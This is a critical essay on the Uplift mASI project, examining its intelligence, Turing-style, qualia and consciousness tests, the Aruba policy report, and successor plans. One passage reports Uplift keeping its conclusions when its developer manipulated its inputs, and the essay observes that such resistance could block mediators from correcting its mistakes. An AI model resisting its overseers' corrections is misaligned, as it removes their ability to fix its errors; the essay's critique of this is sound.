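Under SSIVA, Uplift would have the moral worth of a person only if it could both reason and feel. In 2019 the project set out to test both. Kelley, Twyman and Dambrot laid out the plan in their framework paper. They hypothesized that an ICOM system joined to people would outperform both individuals and ordinary teams, and that it would show enough signs of consciousness to justify more research. A companion paper gave the results.

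Kelley and his co-authors define intelligence as the measured ability to understand, use and generate knowledge independently, and superintelligence as that ability far beyond the human level. They define qualia as the subjective side of perception, such as the way red looks to someone who sees it. Consciousness has no agreed definition, so they rely on ICOM's own theory, in which a system is conscious if it experiences its thoughts through its emotional states.

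The definition of intelligence fits a mediated system poorly. The mASI did not work independently of its mediators, so its score can't measure the intelligence of the software. A system built to follow ICOM's theory will meet the definition of consciousness almost automatically, whether or not the theory is true.

The study compared the intelligence test scores of three groups: more than 30 individuals working alone, a team made up mainly of teenage boys, and the mASI. It also assessed the mASI with a variation on the Turing test, a test for qualia and a rating scale for consciousness.

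### A score at the top of the scale

The intelligence test was the UCMRT, a short matrix-reasoning test from the University of California. Each problem shows a grid of shapes with one missing, and the test taker picks the shape that completes the pattern. The top score is 23. The project reported that the mASI's result was too high to score.

At most, that means the mASI solved every problem, which some people can also do. Because the test has a maximum score of 23, it can't measure ability beyond that level and could not have detected superintelligence even if the mASI had it.

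Five above-average puzzle solvers could also match the mASI's perfect score without any software. Suppose that each solves 70% of the problems, or about 16 of the 23, and that the group always recognizes a correct answer once someone finds it. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will miss a given problem only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵), and the group will get a perfect score in about 95% of attempts. Real groups would do worse because people tend to miss the same hard problems, but a perfect score would still be plausible.

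The team of teenagers was the only check on this, and a poor one. The project did not match the team to the mediators in age, education or experience, so a difference in scores could come from differences between the people. An earlier study by Woolley and her colleagues, whose work Atreides relies on, found that groups with more women tended to score higher on collective intelligence, largely because the women were better at reading other people's mental states. A team of mostly teenage boys is therefore an odd choice to represent human teams in general.

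It is also unclear how Uplift saw the puzzles. Its seed was almost entirely text, and Atreides acknowledges that controlling an image generator would require a more human-like visual system. If people described the grids to Uplift, they may have solved much of each puzzle themselves. For example, someone who writes "each row has one more dot than the row above" has already found the rule and only has to count the dots to get the answer.

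### Ten conversations with the mASI

In the Turing test, a judge talks to a person and a machine without knowing which is which. The project instead told ten people that they were talking to the mASI, and six of them struggled to believe that it wasn't human.

With a sample of ten, the true share could easily be between about 30% and 80%. The bigger problem is that the six doubters were partly right, because people had contributed to the replies. A reader who sensed a person behind the words may have been noticing a mediator's contribution.

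Atreides later gave another reason for Uplift to sound human. In The Entropy Podcast's *Reimagining Intelligence The Future of AGI with Kyrtin Atreides*, an undated interview apparently from around 2025, he says the team accidentally discovered that a seed with a lot of one person's writing produces a "weak digital proxy" of that person. The team joked that his co-founder, Kelley, had made a slightly quirkier clone of himself. Atreides now writes his own posts partly as seed material, and his numbered posts had passed 430 by the time of the interview.

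This finding about ICOM suggests that the seed kept shaping the system's style long after the memory had outgrown it, so even an unmediated reply could sound human because it echoed Kelley. A blind test could have separated these influences by asking judges to tell apart replies from Uplift with mediation, Uplift without it, the mediators alone and Kelley.

### Looking for experience

The qualia test, devised by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, relies on optical illusions, which make people experience something that isn't in the picture. For example, two squares may be the same gray, but one looks darker because of what surrounds it. A program that reads the color values will report that they match. Yampolskiy proposes showing a system new illusions, so that it can't look up the answers, and asking it which of several descriptions fits what it sees. If it keeps choosing the descriptions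 that people choose, he concludes that it has had the same experiences.

The program's answer is not enough to show that it has an experience. A camera with automatic exposure also misjudges brightness because of the surroundings, and few people think that it feels anything. A vision program could make human-like mistakes because it processes contrast much as humans do, whether or not it experiences anything.

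The project itself admitted that the test had a more basic flaw for Uplift, because the mediators' experience affects the result. A mediator who looks at the two squares will see one as darker and can add that to the thought. The mASI then gives the human answer because the mediator had the experience.

Raters using the Porter scale, named after the computer scientist Harry Porter, score a system on a list of traits associated with consciousness and add up the scores. Ratings of the mASI reached 133. Every score depends on the raters' judgment, and they were rating a system whose replies had passed through people. The ratings would be more informative if the same raters had also scored several people and chatbots by e-mail, without knowing which was which.

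The team conceded that the study was not conclusive and that the mASI was not a standalone AGI. These large concessions make the study reasonable as a pilot. It gave the team practice with the tests and some reason to run a better experiment, but it gave no reason to believe that Uplift was superintelligent or conscious.

Atreides has since moved away from the subject of consciousness. On The Entropy Podcast he calls it "the C word" and says he doesn't want to get into discussions that involve it. Avoiding the subject is sensible for someone selling software, but it leaves the moral question open. If SSIVA is right, the team needed to know whether Uplift was sentient before shutting it down.

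### A matched control

A better experiment would use the same mediators throughout and change only the software. They would answer some questions alone, some as a team using an ordinary shared document, and some through ICOM, with the same time and access to information in each case. The questions would need to be hard enough that nobody got them all right, and the graders would not know how each answer was produced.

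| Comparison | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|
| The team against its members working alone | The benefit of pooling people's knowledge |
| The mediators with ICOM against the same people as a team | What ICOM adds |
| Normal ICOM against ICOM with shuffled emotional values | What the emotional values add |
| ICOM with mediators against ICOM through the bypass | What the mediators add |

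The second comparison matters most for the claim that mediation creates something smarter than a group of people. The project would need to repeat it with several groups of mediators, because a single group might happen to include a very good puzzle solver. Today it would make sense to add a group that uses a language model in place of ICOM.

*E-governance Experimental Framework Using a Mediated Artificial Superintelligence (mASI) System Research Study* describes the project's plan to compare groups, but no results from that comparison are on public record.

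Atreides does have one piece of evidence that the software contributed something of its own. On The Entropy Podcast, he says he tried to make Uplift reverse its conclusions by manipulating the emotional values and other data that entered through the mediation system. He says the conclusions stayed the same, and a stray thought, "I see what you did there," appeared where he could see it.

If this happened as he describes, mediators did not simply dictate Uplift's answers. But it's one anecdote without a published log, and the remark is a stock phrase that a program could have picked up from almost any collection of online text. The same resistance that would protect Uplift from mediators' bad conclusions could also keep them from correcting its mistakes, which the project was counting on them to do.

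### The Aruba Report

The January 2022 policy report was a more realistic test than matrix puzzles, because Uplift had to find its own information about a small country and turn it into advice. Atreides says the 13-page report lists steps to take, cites sources, explains the strategy, recommends partnerships, identifies competing interests and suggests further data to collect.

That is a good outline for a policy report, and producing one would have been impressive for an automated system in early 2022, before ChatGPT. How impressive depends on the quality of the advice, the accuracy of the citations and how much of the work people did. The report covers half a dozen areas in only about two pages each. In that space, a competent consultant could give sensible recommendations on tourism or energy that the government had already heard many times.

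Neither Atreides nor the AGI Laboratory, in its closing statement on the project, names an outside judge. There is no public evidence that Aruba's government adopted any of the advice. The project could have asked a few economists who knew the region to grade its report and a human consultant's without telling them which was which.

Atreides also says the team's monitoring revealed "a degree of emotional control" in Uplift during this work. That might be useful for a system that has to stick to a long task, but it's a claim about internal numbers and doesn't show that the advice was good.

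### "By a very wide margin"

In November 2023, Atreides ranked Uplift above every other AI system based on this report. GPT-4 had been out for eight months, and he could have given it the same assignment. Instead, the direct comparison in his paper is a single question, the Ozymandias Test, which he wrote and graded himself.

Atreides objects to researchers who let a language model grade its own answers, and says that even someone with no background in AI would spot the problem within five seconds. He is right that self-grading is weak evidence, but the same objection applies to a laboratory that grades its own system's policy report.

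He also argues that a benchmark is worthless if its questions were already in a model's training data. Older tests do have this problem, but two newer results are much harder to dismiss this way.

The first is the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced it in "Remote Labor Index", the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic (November 2026), in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2", reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The Aruba Report needed a test much like this one, comparing a piece of commissioned work with what a professional produced.

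The second is ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it must work out the rules by acting. "ARC-AGI-3" (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports that people could solve all the environments at launch, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

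These results settle which system is ahead today, though they don't directly settle which was ahead in November 2023. Nothing on record suggests that Uplift could have completed four in ten freelance projects to a professional standard, and its builders designed it to run in slow motion. Yet the host of The Entropy Podcast still introduces the AGI Laboratory as home to what Atreides describes as the most advanced AI system on the planet. In the same interview, Atreides says that agents based on language models fail whenever experts look closely at their work. The Remote Labor Index results contradict this, since agents still fail on most projects but succeed on 41.3%.

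### Whether language models learn or understand

Atreides's claim that language models neither learn nor understand concerns both what they can do and what happens inside them. Atreides says that learning is "cumulative value over time" and that understanding produces it. Uplift formed new connections in its memory during the Ozymandias Test, whereas answering a question does not change a language model's internal settings.

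Atreides has a point about the model by itself. But training a model is also cumulative, and a model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game has learned something in the ordinary sense, even if it later forgets it. Developers can also give a model a database to save notes for later. Uplift worked similarly, storing new knowledge in a graph memory rather than in the language model that wrote its sentences. Atreides could reply that ICOM's memory is much richer than a file of notes, but that would be a claim about which system learns better, and it could be tested.

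High scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model can find and use the rules of a new environment, which is much of what people look for when judging whether someone understands a game. They don't show that the model grasps concepts as a person does, or that it experiences anything. Atreides holds that a system can give the right answers by parroting, so no score would change his mind.

He would then need another kind of evidence, and he has little. To support his statement that language models neither learn nor understand, he cites two articles from the general press, one by the linguist Noam Chomsky and two colleagues and one by the historian Yuval Noah Harari. He also describes how ICOM processes a thought, but describing a design doesn't measure understanding. If right answers aren't enough to show that GPT-4 understood a question, a six-word reply and a 13-page report aren't enough to show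 that Uplift did.

### Norn and the eighth generation

According to the AGI Laboratory's closing statement, Norn, the rebuilt version of Uplift, includes a new component that a member of the laboratory owned and major financial firms had used. Atreides says Norn can communicate with anything that uses the internet's basic protocols. The laboratory also said it was moving into its Series A funding round, usually a startup's first large investment from venture capital firms.

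Progress seems to have been slow. On The Entropy Podcast, several years after Uplift closed, Atreides describes the eighth generation as still under construction. He says Uplift had a lot of "engineering debt", meaning shortcuts that helped the team start its research sooner but that it now has to replace. The team took a list of 20 requirements to the leading graph database companies, which all said they couldn't or wouldn't meet it, so the team filed a patent on its own method. BounceWatch's *Norn.ai*, an undated entry in a startup directory, lists six employees and a "pre-seed" funding stage, which is earlier than Series A, and says commercial deployment will follow funding. Such directories are often out of date, but there is no public record of a working eighth-generation system as of December 2026.

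Atreides says Uplift already met many mid-range definitions of AGI, but he doesn't specify which ones. He thinks that to meet the most demanding definitions, it still needed to operate in real time, scale its computing resources up and down, and improve its own code. These are reasonable engineering goals because they would make a system faster or more powerful. But if Uplift's reasoning was mostly its mediators' reasoning, running the software faster won't make it meet those definitions.

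Atreides sensibly plans to demonstrate Uplift's successor in cybersecurity, because it is very hard to prove that a program understands something but fairly easy to tell whether someone has broken into it. He reports that nobody breached Uplift in its two and a half years of contact with the public, and he looks forward to having professional hackers test the new system.

This would be the project's first test with a result that outsiders control. A program that ignored every message would be very hard to manipulate without being intelligent or useful, so the testers should also check that the system does valuable work while under attack. Atreides expects a successful attack to require ability four standard deviations above the human norm. On a normal curve, that is about one person in 30,000, or roughly a quarter of a million people worldwide, not counting those who use AI to help them.

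Until then, outsiders have little evidence to judge by. The 2019 study has no known replication, and Uplift has no known score on a benchmark also used to test other AI systems. Holloway's article for Mind Matters is the only substantial outside critique on record. The laboratory could still help by releasing its archive, including the mediators' contributions to the Aruba Report.

### Bias detection

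Atreides's work on cognitive bias has been more open to inspection. The Cognitive Bias Foundation started its bias detection project in 2019 and had completed three rounds of tests on a new version by May 2023. One round used 150 quotations, six from each of 25 people. The software checked for signs of bias in four broad categories and 20 subcategories, and a version that ran on a local computer checked for each of 188 individual biases.

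In their paper on the system, Atreides and Kelley compared it with a small group of volunteers who marked the biases they found in the same text. There was no established answer key, so they used the volunteers' pooled judgments as one. The software did better than the average volunteer but worse than the best one.

Scoring against this kind of answer key measures agreement with the volunteers, who may overlook the same biases or see bias in opinions they dislike, so "better than the average human" is a more modest result than it sounds. But unlike the Aruba Report, the study has a human baseline and reports where the software lost. The team also released its documentation for download in the Cognitive Bias Foundation's *2023 Cognitive Bias Detection System Study Files*, so skeptics can check the work.
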